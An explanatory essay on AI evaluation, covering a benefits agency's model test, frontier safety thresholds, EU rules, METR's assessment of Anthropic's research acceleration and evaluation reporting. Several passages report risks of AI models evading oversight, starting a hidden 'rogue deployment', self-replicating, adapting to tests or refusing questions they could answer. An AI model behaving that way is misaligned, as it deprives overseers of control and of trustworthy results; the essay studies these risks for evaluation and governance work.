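The clerks were the most accurate, followed by model A and then model B. But model A made more serious errors than the clerks, so it fails the director's condition for sending letters by itself. Model B made fewer than the clerks, but a difference of six letters could easily be due to chance, so it hasn't clearly met the condition either, and the remaining option is to use a model only for drafting.

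Suppose a clerk takes 20 minutes to write a reply, 5 minutes to approve a good draft and 20 minutes to check and repair a bad one. A letter that the model passes on also takes 20 minutes. The average is 7.7 minutes per letter with model A and about 8.5 with model B. At $30 an hour and 50,000 letters a year, model B would cost about $19,000 more in clerks' time. But if clerks overlook a third of the serious errors, model A would lead to about 1,000 serious errors a year and model B to about 330. Model B would therefore cost about $28 for each serious error it prevented. It is much easier for a director to weigh that $28 against a missed payment than to compare 82% with 77%.

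The price of the models hardly matters here. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. If a letter takes 20,000 tokens of input, mostly from the handbook, and 2,000 of output, the bigger model costs 24 cents per letter and the smaller one 6 cents. The difference pays for about 22 seconds of a clerk's time. Price would matter much more to a business that processes millions of short messages without human checks.

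### What the test would still miss

The most important number in that calculation, the third of serious errors that clerks would overlook, is a guess. The test can't measure it because no clerk works with the drafts. People may check less carefully after seeing fifty good drafts in a row. The agency needs a trial or a closely watched pilot to find out how many errors clerks would miss.

Three hundred letters are also too few to find rare failures reliably. If a model makes a disastrous mistake in one letter out of 1,000, the agency would send about 50 such letters a year, but there is a 74% chance that the test would include none. The sample might include only two or three letters in Amharic, too few to judge how well the model handles the language. The specialists might also misunderstand the rules in the same way the clerks do, and so mark the same wrong reply as correct every time.

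The results will also become outdated because benefit rules change, suppliers update their models, and people may write differently once they know that a machine reads their letters first. The agency can keep the 300 letters private and rerun the test on them whenever the supplier changes the model, as long as staff update the answers when the rules change. The contract should forbid the supplier from training on the letters.

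During the pilot, clerks could record what was wrong with each draft by picking from a short list. The agency would then learn whether the problem is deadlines, tone or missing information, and could add more letters of that kind to its test. Some of the teams that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had added menus like this because they couldn't tell from a thumbs-down what had gone wrong.

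### The objection to private tests

Critics of companies' internal tests point out that outsiders can't check them or compare the results with anyone else's. Li, Tang and colleagues note that companies rarely share their testing tools or open them to outside scrutiny.

The complaint about comparison matters little when a buyer is making its own decision. The agency only has to compare model A, model B and its clerks, which all answer the same letters. It doesn't need to know how they compare with a model it can't buy. Another benefits agency would have more reason to complain, because it can't tell whether "82%" means the same thing in its own office. The two agencies could solve much of this by sharing their marking criteria and exchanging some anonymised letters.

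The lack of scrutiny is a more serious problem, because nobody outside the agency will read its 300 letters and notice mistakes in the marking. The manager who wants to buy model A may also be the person who runs the test. The practitioner who asked about groundedness worried that her company would ignore results it didn't like, which is easier when no one else can see them. Writing down the decision rule in advance and paying an outside specialist to re-mark a sample both help, and neither is expensive.

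Publishing a test doesn't guarantee that it is good, either. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI published verdicts on four benchmarks in October 2026 and found three of them flawed. It couldn't judge another four because there was too little information. Public leaderboards are also becoming less open. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on tests with private questions or withheld answers, giving up some of the openness that used to distinguish a benchmark from an internal test. But it still runs the same questions on every model and, unlike a company testing its own product, has no product in the ranking.

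The objection is therefore strongest when a supplier quotes its own private test to a buyer. If the maker of model A reports 95% accuracy on "real benefits letters" that nobody else may see, the agency can't check how the maker chose the letters, who marked them or how many other tests the maker left out. The agency should give that figure very little weight and ask to test the model on its own letters instead.

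## Safety thresholds and regulation: what companies and governments need to know

The benefits agency can compare a model's results with its clerks' error rate and stop using the model if things go badly. A company deciding whether to release a very capable model often has neither advantage, because the harm it worries about, such as an attack with a biological weapon, may have no useful track record, and a single case could be a disaster. Several companies therefore rely on thresholds, which are abilities they have named in advance as too dangerous without safeguards.

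### How a threshold decision works

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) outlines the procedure. A company first works out with experts how a model could contribute to severe harm. It then identifies the ability that would make this possible and tests its models for that ability. If a model has it, some companies' frameworks require particular safeguards. Others require a second assessment that takes safeguards into account before the company decides whether to release the model.

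The Forum describes three common types of test. The one that takes the fewest resources is a relative capability assessment, which compares the new model with one the company has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model already released without safeguards, the company can argue that it is safe too. This usually works for models that are well behind the best ones. The company has to check that the model is answering the questions incorrectly rather than refusing them, because a model may refuse questions it could answer.

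The company developing a frontier model can't argue that it is safe by pointing to a stronger earlier model, so it may need a bottleneck assessment. Experts identify a step that stops most people from causing the harm, such as laboratory skills, and the company tests whether the model can get a novice past it. If the model can't, the risk should be low even if everyone had access to it. This reasoning fails if the experts picked the wrong step.

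A threat simulation avoids that assumption by having novices attempt a safe imitation of a large part of the attack, some with the model and some without. The company then compares the two groups' success rates. This is the most direct evidence of the three, but it takes much more time and expert work than a benchmark.

In all three, the company starts with the decision it has to make and designs a test to inform it. Carro and colleagues' worry about tests chosen out of habit therefore applies less to threshold tests, at least as the Forum describes them. But the Forum summarises its own members' practices, so its report doesn't show how carefully any one company follows them.

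### From a test result to a risk

Deciding what a result means is the difficult part. In an invented example, 80 people without laboratory training attempt a harmless stand-in for part of an attack. Of the 40 who can use the model, 10 succeed (25%), compared with 4 of the 40 who can't (10%). The model seems to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, but the 95% margin of error is about 16 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to about 31 points.

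The company's decision now depends on how it worded its rule. If the rule requires safeguards only when a study finds a statistically significant effect, the company can release the model without them, and a smaller study would make that outcome even more likely. If the rule instead requires the company to show that the model adds less than 10 points, the same data are not enough. The company would need about 110 people in each group to have a good chance of passing, even if the model gave no help at all. The wording will matter more often as companies run more such experiments. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that human uplift studies increasingly inform decisions about deploying and governing the most advanced models.

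Even a precise result covers only part of the risk. A simple model of the harm is:

extra successful attacks per year = people who try × share who get past the safeguards × increase in each person's chance of success

If 10 people a year attempt an attack, 10% of them get past the safeguards, and the model raises their chance of success by 15 percentage points, the expected increase is 10 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.15 attacks a year, or about one every seven years. If 100 people try, the increase is 1.5 a year. The experiment measures only the 15-point increase, and only on a stand-in task. The number of people who would try has to come from another source, probably intelligence agencies or criminologists, and may be little better than a guess.

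A government therefore shouldn't treat "below the threshold" as a measurement of risk. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to demand evidence for the specific claim a company makes, because companies often test narrow tasks and then claim more than the results support. In the example, the company could say that it found no significant effect among 80 novices on one task. It would need much more evidence for the broader claim that the model does not help people make weapons.

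### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns this kind of procedure into commitments. Signing is voluntary, but a company can show that it meets its duties under the AI Act by following the Code. The safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and names four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories define measurable risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do, and they commit not to go ahead if they find the risk unacceptable.

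Under Appendix 3, a proper evaluation has internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is true of the test as the company ran it, not caused by a fault in the method. Reproducibility means that someone using the same data, methods and code would get consistent results. Evaluators must draw out a model's abilities as well as a realistic attacker could. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model unless an exception applies.

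These are the right properties to ask for, and an evaluation that had them all would avoid most of the problems described in earlier sections. But the Code states them only as principles, so a regulator could reasonably argue that 80 novices are too few for a valid result, and the company could reply that no accepted standard requires more. Threat simulations are also much harder to reproduce than benchmarks, because repeating one takes new novices and more money, and the company may have replaced the model by the time the repeat is finished.

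The rules on outside evaluators have a similar gap. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. They report that outside evaluators often get limited model access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. The flexible wording has some advantages, since the access an evaluator needs varies with the risk and will change as models do, but it lets the company judge first how closely others may examine it.

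### The gap between public benchmarks and the EU's list

The Code lists capabilities and tendencies that could make a model dangerous. In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), Prandi, Suriani and colleagues checked how well public benchmarks cover that list. They took 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks and had an AI model judge which items on the list, if any, each question tests.

Caban, citing the study, reports that 61.6% of the relevant coverage concerned the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. Evading human oversight, self-replication and autonomous AI development, all central to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, had no coverage.

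The percentages depend on how the AI judge classified the questions. It could plausibly count almost any factual question as a test of hallucination, since a model that doesn't know the answer may invent one. The 61.6% may therefore reflect how many factual questions benchmarks contain more than how much their makers care about hallucination. The zeros are harder to explain this way, but they apply only to the benchmarks in the study.

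One reply is that companies don't rely on public benchmarks to test for these abilities. A list of questions is a poor way to find out whether a model can copy itself to another computer, because an evaluator would have to give the model a computer and watch what it does. There are also good reasons not to publish a detailed test of how to escape supervision.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, based on access to the models and unpublished information from the companies. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people's knowledge. The public benchmarks had no questions about this kind of risk.

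The study is weak evidence that nobody tests for loss of control, but much better evidence that a regulator couldn't check for it using the popular benchmarks. This seriously limits a government that has no inside access or is dealing with a developer that has never run such tests. It also means outsiders usually have to trust someone else's account of the results that matter most to safety, even though they can compare models' knowledge of science in great detail.

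### Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

In November 2026 one of these thresholds became a practical question. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI development, because dangerous abilities could arrive sooner and leave less time to prepare. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI is the cause, rather than something else such as more computing power.

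Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's attempt to measure, from inside Anthropic, how fast the company is improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for just over eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

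The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", but it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

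A threshold of 2 is well inside all of these ranges, so the measurement can't show whether Anthropic had crossed it. The baselines may also differ. METR used the average rate over 20 months, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. A faster baseline would give a lower ratio.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, making the later improvement look too large, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A threshold that appears to be about the pace of research therefore depends partly on what benchmark scores mean.

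The second part of the threshold is even harder to assess. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the rate from 1 to about 1.7. Whether that satisfies the policy depends on whether AI must account for all of the doubling or only most of it.

### What Anthropic redacted

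METR's conclusion is also hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. According to Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, the redactions include METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause.

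Anthropic's explanation is reasonable. If the danger is that AI progress is becoming too fast, publishing the methods that made it faster could add to it. But a company could give the same explanation for removing something embarrassing, and readers would have no way to tell the difference.

METR had negotiated some protection against this. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, say whether its findings depended on them, and share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are missing, but they can't judge the missing evidence for themselves, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

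*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one indicator implied 1.97. A regulator who read only the public version could make a quite different decision from one who knew that the estimate was close to 2 and uncertain.

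METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The threshold is meant to give warning before the danger is high, so crossing it shouldn't by itself mean that a catastrophe is likely.

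In May, the outside evaluator METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its size and wording, and because people have difficulty estimating the model's effects.

### Why Anthropic acted on expected progress

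Anthropic first wrote in its filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The policy allows this because it covers both observed and expected acceleration. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's wording lets it avoid conceding this or addressing whether its earlier public estimate was too low. But acting on a forecast is defensible whatever the company's motive, because waiting until everyone agrees on the measurement would delay an early warning.

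Suppose a company's rate of progress has doubled, and that future estimates of the speedup are about as uncertain as METR's. The estimate will then come out below 2 about half the time. By a rough calculation, the company would have to act when the estimate reached about 1.5 to have a 95% chance of noticing the doubling. Acting that early would also cause more false alarms, because a company whose progress had sped up only 1.5 times would set off the alarm about half the time. That may be acceptable if an alarm means extra security and a careful review, but companies will resist it if it means stopping development for months.

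When a forecast is the trigger, a company can more easily adjust it to suit its plans than it could a measurement, since outsiders can at least ask how something was measured. In this case, Anthropic's forecast led it to declare the threshold met, but a less cautious company could say that it expects progress to slow. A law that relied on expected progress would probably need to require companies to record their forecasts regularly, so that regulators could later compare them with what happened.

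### Why the measurement is getting harder

METR's best-known measurement is a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. Public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers METR can check.

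To measure a time horizon, METR needs to know how long each task takes people. Having three skilled people attempt each of 50 tasks of 27 hours would take about 4,000 hours. If the trend continued for another year, the tasks would have to be about ten times as long, and the timing would take about 40,000 hours, or around 20 years of one person's working time. By then the models would have changed many times. METR can estimate task lengths instead of timing people, but the result then depends on how good the estimates are.

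Human performance is also becoming less useful as a comparison. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. Evaluators can still rank models against each other on such tasks, but they can no longer use human performance to show how much further the models have to go.

Models still do badly on tasks that require judgement, but nobody can score these tasks automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks that METR tried. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

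Choosing a good research question is part of doing research, so it matters for the threshold. METR's doubling estimate covers well-specified tasks, on which progress may be faster than on the rest of research. A regulator would want to know whether models are also getting better at deciding what to work on. So far, the evidence comes from a few slow, expensive tests that depend on expert opinion.

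### Outside auditors by the end of 2026

METR's work at Anthropic was a voluntary arrangement between the two organisations, and the US government now wants outside checks at more companies. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both deadlines follow from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

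The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. This may not matter much if the auditors spend January getting to know the company, but it would be a problem if their contracts fixed what they could examine. The standards also concern internal controls rather than a model's abilities. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test in its policy and reported the results to the right committee without learning whether those tests could detect a dangerous model.

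OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of a September promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

Greater access would allow evaluators to look at more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two reasons why this matters. Outsiders have often tested only the final version, shortly before release, when the company may already have been using earlier versions internally for a long time. The risk also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warning signs, which no test of the model can measure. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an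 interest in the conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on who does the work.

Access doesn't guarantee a useful result, however. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that access produces useful results. METR, for example, had eleven weeks inside Anthropic and saw a great deal, but outsiders received a conclusion and only a minority of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Giving a regulator the right to read the unredacted report would put it in a much better position than the public, without revealing the company's methods to competitors.

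The evaluator's independence also matters, because readers who can't see the evidence have to trust the evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and whose payment doesn't depend on the findings. It also calls for companies to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

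Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, thinks the Forum's more detailed rules still leave large loopholes. Their employment check doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, and no rule can stop an evaluator from worrying that it will lose access next time if its report is harsh. A hypothetical case in which an evaluator receives a job offer during an evaluation shows that the rules would permit a conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that one has distorted a real result. The worry about future access is still hard to dismiss while companies choose their own evaluators. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in public is reassuring, but it is only one case. If a government assigned the evaluators, a company would have less power to punish an unwelcome finding.

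### Governing by inquiry instead of by score

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, published online August 2026), Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that better tests and auditors will not be enough, because once a measure becomes a target, companies optimise for it and it stops being a good measure. They compare this to Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car behaved during it. They add that an AI model can adapt to a test without anyone telling it to.

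One proposal would change oversight in three ways. Overseers would regularly check, with affected people and independent researchers, whether their tests still measure the right thing. They would use several measures that can contradict each other, because a single score hides trade-offs. When a test stopped working, they would find out why before replacing it. Every major evaluation framework would also have a sunset clause, so it would expire unless someone showed it was still valid. Warning signs that a test no longer works would include a sudden jump in scores, leading models that all score about the same, and scores that rise without a matching improvement in real use.

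Gasser and colleagues go further than the evidence when they treat the decay of every metric as inevitable. A private test that developers never see may last much longer than a public one. The history of public leaderboards still justifies the general concern, and regulators could adopt regular reviews without accepting that all tests must fail.

Regulators want definitive thresholds, as Gasser and colleagues acknowledge, and with good reason. A government that delays a company's product must be able to explain which rule the company broke. The company needs to know the rule beforehand, and a court may have to decide whether the regulator applied it fairly. If a regulator delayed a product only because an inquiry found the evidence worrying, the company would have struggled to predict the decision and could easily challenge it. If the inquiry had no deadline, the company could also release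 the model before it finished.

Anthropic's threshold shows the weakness of the alternative, because it is less precise than it looks. METR's best estimate was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and people who had read the same policy disagreed about whether the company had crossed the threshold. A regulator that waited for a measurement above 2 could have acted too late, or acted because of an error in an index.

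The two approaches work better together if the score starts an inquiry but doesn't decide its outcome. The EU's AI Act already does something like this with computing power. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception. This threshold is crude, but everyone can see when a model has passed it. The Frontier Model Forum's sequence of tests works similarly, since a poor result on a comparison that takes few resources leads to a deeper assessment.

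A regulator could require an outside investigation whenever a company's estimate of how much AI is accelerating its AI research reached 1.5, or every six months regardless of the estimate. The evaluators would get a fixed number of weeks and access to unredacted evidence, and the company would have to keep its stronger safeguards in place until they reported. This trigger would be clear enough to enforce without assuming that evaluators can reliably distinguish 1.9 from 2.1.

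This would need an organisation with the authority and staff to run the investigation. Gasser and colleagues think existing institutions can't yet work in this way and leave it to other researchers to identify the right form of organisation. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) are more optimistic about the legal side, arguing that existing law on performance measurement, evidence-based policy and public procurement already authorises continuing evaluation.

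A sunset clause also needs a rule for what happens when a test expires before anyone has agreed on a replacement. If the threshold lapsed, a company would have a reason to delay agreement on a new test. Keeping the safeguards in force until the regulator approves one would instead give the company a reason to help finish it quickly.

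## What evaluation reports leave out

Regulators and buyers often rely on tests that somebody else ran, and they usually have only the report. Even a sound test can mislead them if the report leaves out the choices behind the result. For example, if model A scored 84% with the benefits handbook, an office that uses the model without the handbook should expect a lower score, but the office can't know this from the number alone.

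To interpret a score, a reader needs to know:

- the purpose of the test, including the decision the evaluator wanted to inform;
- the construct, and which parts of it the test leaves out;
- the exact version of the system, and when the test took place;
- the settings, such as reasoning effort, tools and scaffold;
- the effort spent on elicitation for each system;
- the grader, and how often people checked its marks;
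- the uncertainty, and whether it covers new questions or only repeated runs;
- the failures, including how serious they were;
- the limits, especially any conclusions that the result doesn't support.

### Missing dates and settings

Published research often lacks even the simplest of these. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Of the papers whose full text it checked, only 18.4% gave the date of the evaluation. Among those on reasoning models, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on or off, a setting that greatly changed GPT-6 Astra's score in the standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3.

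An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts also drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine researchers testing GPT-4o mini on medical diagnosis without reasoning, tools or web search. The researchers conclude in their abstract that language models fail at diagnosis, a newspaper reports that AI does, and a doctor cannot tell that the result concerns one small model with most of its features turned off.

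Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the median paper tested a model about 10 points below the best one available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The size of the gap is quite uncertain, because they had to estimate most of the evaluation dates. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.5 points. They also didn't repeat any of the evaluations with better models, so they can't say how many conclusions would change.

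### How Evaluation Cards builds its records

*Evaluation Cards*, published in June 2026, covers individual benchmark results as well as advice on reporting them. The researchers narrowed 748 possible sources to 52 studies for their review and extracted 730 recommendations. They also interviewed people who run evaluations or use the results (10 according to the abstract, though the paper lists 12). Nearly all the technical evaluators wanted enough detail to repeat a test, and all the policy participants wanted to know who had reported a result.

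The researchers then built software that combines benchmark descriptions, evaluation results and model details. The descriptions come from a project in which an AI model drafts them from papers and code repositories. The results come from EveryEvalEver, the shared database that IBM Research describes, and the model details come from public catalogues. The software matches different names for the same thing, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4". It then flags missing settings, sparse documentation and conflicting scores, and shows whether the developer or an outsider reported each result.

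By June the collection had about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The software grouped these into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, and 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting, usually the temperature or the maximum length of an answer. For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

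The researchers also give a median documentation score of 10.7% per benchmark, or 3 of 28 fields. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had an AI-drafted description, so the median almost certainly falls on a benchmark without one. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description were 93% complete and the others 11%. The median is therefore low mostly because the collection lacks descriptions, and the benchmarks' own papers may contain much of the missing information. Similarly, a developer may have published the temperature in an appendix that never reached the database, so the share of results published without their settings could be well below 96.5%.

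GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, ranges from 84.7% to 98.9% depending on who reports it. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be matching errors, since the software identified only 77.4% of benchmark names correctly in a check. The researchers' most dramatic example, scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2" on one benchmark, could also involve two different models, because Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes. Such comparisons are usually impossible, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have results from only one party.

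### Whether disclosure is the main weakness

Reporting and transparency come up in 44% of the 730 recommendations. The practical side of running a test comes up far less often, with monitoring after release in 5% and instrumentation, such as tools and logging, in 2%. The researchers conclude that people think the weaknesses of AI evaluation are "failures of disclosure rather than of practice".

That conclusion is about opinion, and the counts support it only weakly. One recommendation could have up to five of these labels, so advice to choose a better metric and explain the choice would count under both metrics and reporting. When the reviewers had to give each recommendation a single type, 22% were about design and 15% about reporting. The search terms also included "audit", "standard" and "governance", which probably brought in many documents by people particularly interested in transparency.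 Writers can also recommend fuller reporting for any test, while advice on logging tools requires more specialised knowledge.

Studies of the tests themselves have found plenty of bad practice. Zhu and colleagues found scoring faults in seven of ten agent benchmarks, including a scoring program that passed an agent for doing nothing. A more detailed report would not have fixed that program, but outsiders need the details of a test to find such faults. It is therefore sensible to ask for more disclosure first, even if most of the weakness turns out to be in how evaluators design and run their tests.

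### Who ran the test, and with what access

A reader may also need information about the evaluator. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose that reports cover six kinds of context and explain the evaluators' justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout. They based the list on 25 earlier papers and refined it through interviews with 10 experts. They then checked 20 reports on leading models, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. For each kind of context, they scored a report 0 if it left the information out, 1 if the information was minimal and 2 if it was comprehensive.

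| Kind of context | What the report should explain | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What the evaluators tested, why, and when the result expires | 1.25 |
| Method | How they ran the test and how to read the scores | 1.15 |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how readers can get errors corrected | 1.10 |
| Identity | The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | What access, time, money and computing power they had | 0.35 |
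| Integrity | Who chose and paid them, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

Only 7 of the 20 reports specified the evaluators' access or resources. This matters most when a report says a model could not do something dangerous, since a team with two days and a basic interface could easily miss an ability that a team with two months would find. Only three reports covered how the organisation had selected evaluators, their contracts or their conflicts of interest. Even those tended to describe the people who provided a human baseline, not the evaluators. None stated when its findings would expire, for example after further training.

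The scores measure only how much a report explains. A team with no outside review could get full marks for that item by saying so and giving a reason. The sample is also small and now fairly old. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic stated how long the work took, the number of staff and the terms of payment, so at least one evaluator now supplies much of what was missing.

Weak requirements may partly explain the gaps. Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and companies' own policies. Eight required or recommended reporting on integrity, and only two on access and resources.

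### The Canadian list and the NIST draft

Canada's institute has a shorter list. According to ISED, evaluators should at least share the test's purpose and the uses it applies to, the method, the model and its settings, the caveats and uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. The list doesn't explicitly include the effort spent on elicitation or examples of failures, both of which the benefits agency would want. It does include conflicts of interest, which most reports in Staufer and colleagues' sample left out.

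NIST's August draft on the TEVV-Athlon framework, AI 200-2, explains how to design an assessment but doesn't provide a template for reporting one. (TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation".) As NIST describes it, an organisation builds a set of "events" and "tools" that produce data on the concepts it wants to measure. NIST asked for comments by 6 October from people who write evaluation reports and people who use them, such as procurement specialists.

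Marks (2026) writes in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* that the last of the draft's four stages is to "synthesize and interrogate" the results. Before relying on any result, Marks, a risk consultant, would want to know what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose these measurements, which assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what it didn't test. A buyer could ask the same questions of a supplier that advertises a high benchmark score.

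### Two reports of the same test

Suppose a second benefits agency hears about the first agency's test on 300 letters and asks for the results. About half of its own letters are appeals. The first agency could send this:

> Model A answered 82% of benefits letters correctly, and model B answered 77%.

The second agency would probably buy model A. A fuller report, with some further invented details, might read:

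> We wanted to know whether either model could send or draft replies to our post. We tested whether the replies were correct, but not whether people found them easy to understand. In November 2026, we gave the current versions of both models 300 letters drawn at random from last year's post. The models had our handbook, ran on their default settings and could pass a letter to a clerk. We spent three days tuning the instructions for each model on 40 other letters. Benefits specialists marked the replies without knowing who wrote them. A second specialist marked 100 of the replies, and the two agreed on 92. Model A answered 246 letters correctly (82%) and model B 231 (77%), a gap of 5 points, plus or minus about 5. Model A made 18 serious errors, meaning errors that could cost someone money, and model B made 6. Sixty of the letters were appeals. Model A answered 36 of these correctly and made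 12 of its serious errors on them, mostly by giving the wrong deadline. Model B answered 45 correctly, made 2 serious errors and passed most of the other appeals to a clerk. We had too few letters in other languages to judge how the models handle them. Neither supplier paid for the test or saw the letters. The results may not hold if the models or the benefit rules change.

The second agency can now adjust the results to its own mix of letters. If half of them are appeals, model A would answer about 74% correctly and model B about 76%, so model A's lead disappears. Model A would also make a serious error in about 11% of replies, compared with 2.5% for model B. With only 60 appeals in the test, the difference in correct replies could be due to chance, but the difference in serious errors, 12 against 2, probably isn't.

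The second agency would therefore have good reason to prefer model B, provided it has enough clerks to handle the letters model B passes to them. The appeals it receives may differ from the first agency's, so it should still test both models on a sample of its own, using the fuller report to decide where to concentrate the test.

### What evaluators can't or shouldn't publish

Sometimes the evaluator isn't free to publish this much. Outside evaluators usually need the developer's permission to access a commercial model, and non-disclosure agreements can hinder independent review. Staufer and colleagues suggest redaction as a simple way to protect confidential details, but it can also remove what a reader most needs, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report did.

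Other details would be dangerous to publish. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon may contain correct instructions for making one, and a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help others do the same. ISED recommends that evaluators instead explain how they built and checked the questions, and perhaps add harmless made-up examples. Readers can then judge the general method but can't check the scoring key for wrong answers, so it would help if a second trusted team inspected the questions and published its opinion of them.

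### Too much for one reader

A report can also be too detailed for the people who have to act on it. Staufer and colleagues' interviewees thought that policymakers lacked the time and technical background to read evaluation reports closely, and that other evaluators currently made more use of them. Full reporting also takes up evaluators' time, which is a particular problem for small organisations.

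*Evaluation Cards* addresses this with two views of the same record. A researcher sees which settings are missing, while other readers see a plain summary, where they learn that nobody documented how the model was prompted. This seems a good solution, and some interviewees liked it, but the researchers have not yet systematically studied whether it helps people interpret results. Someone also has to decide what goes into the summary. If the first agency's summary had left out the appeals, the second agency might still have bought model A.

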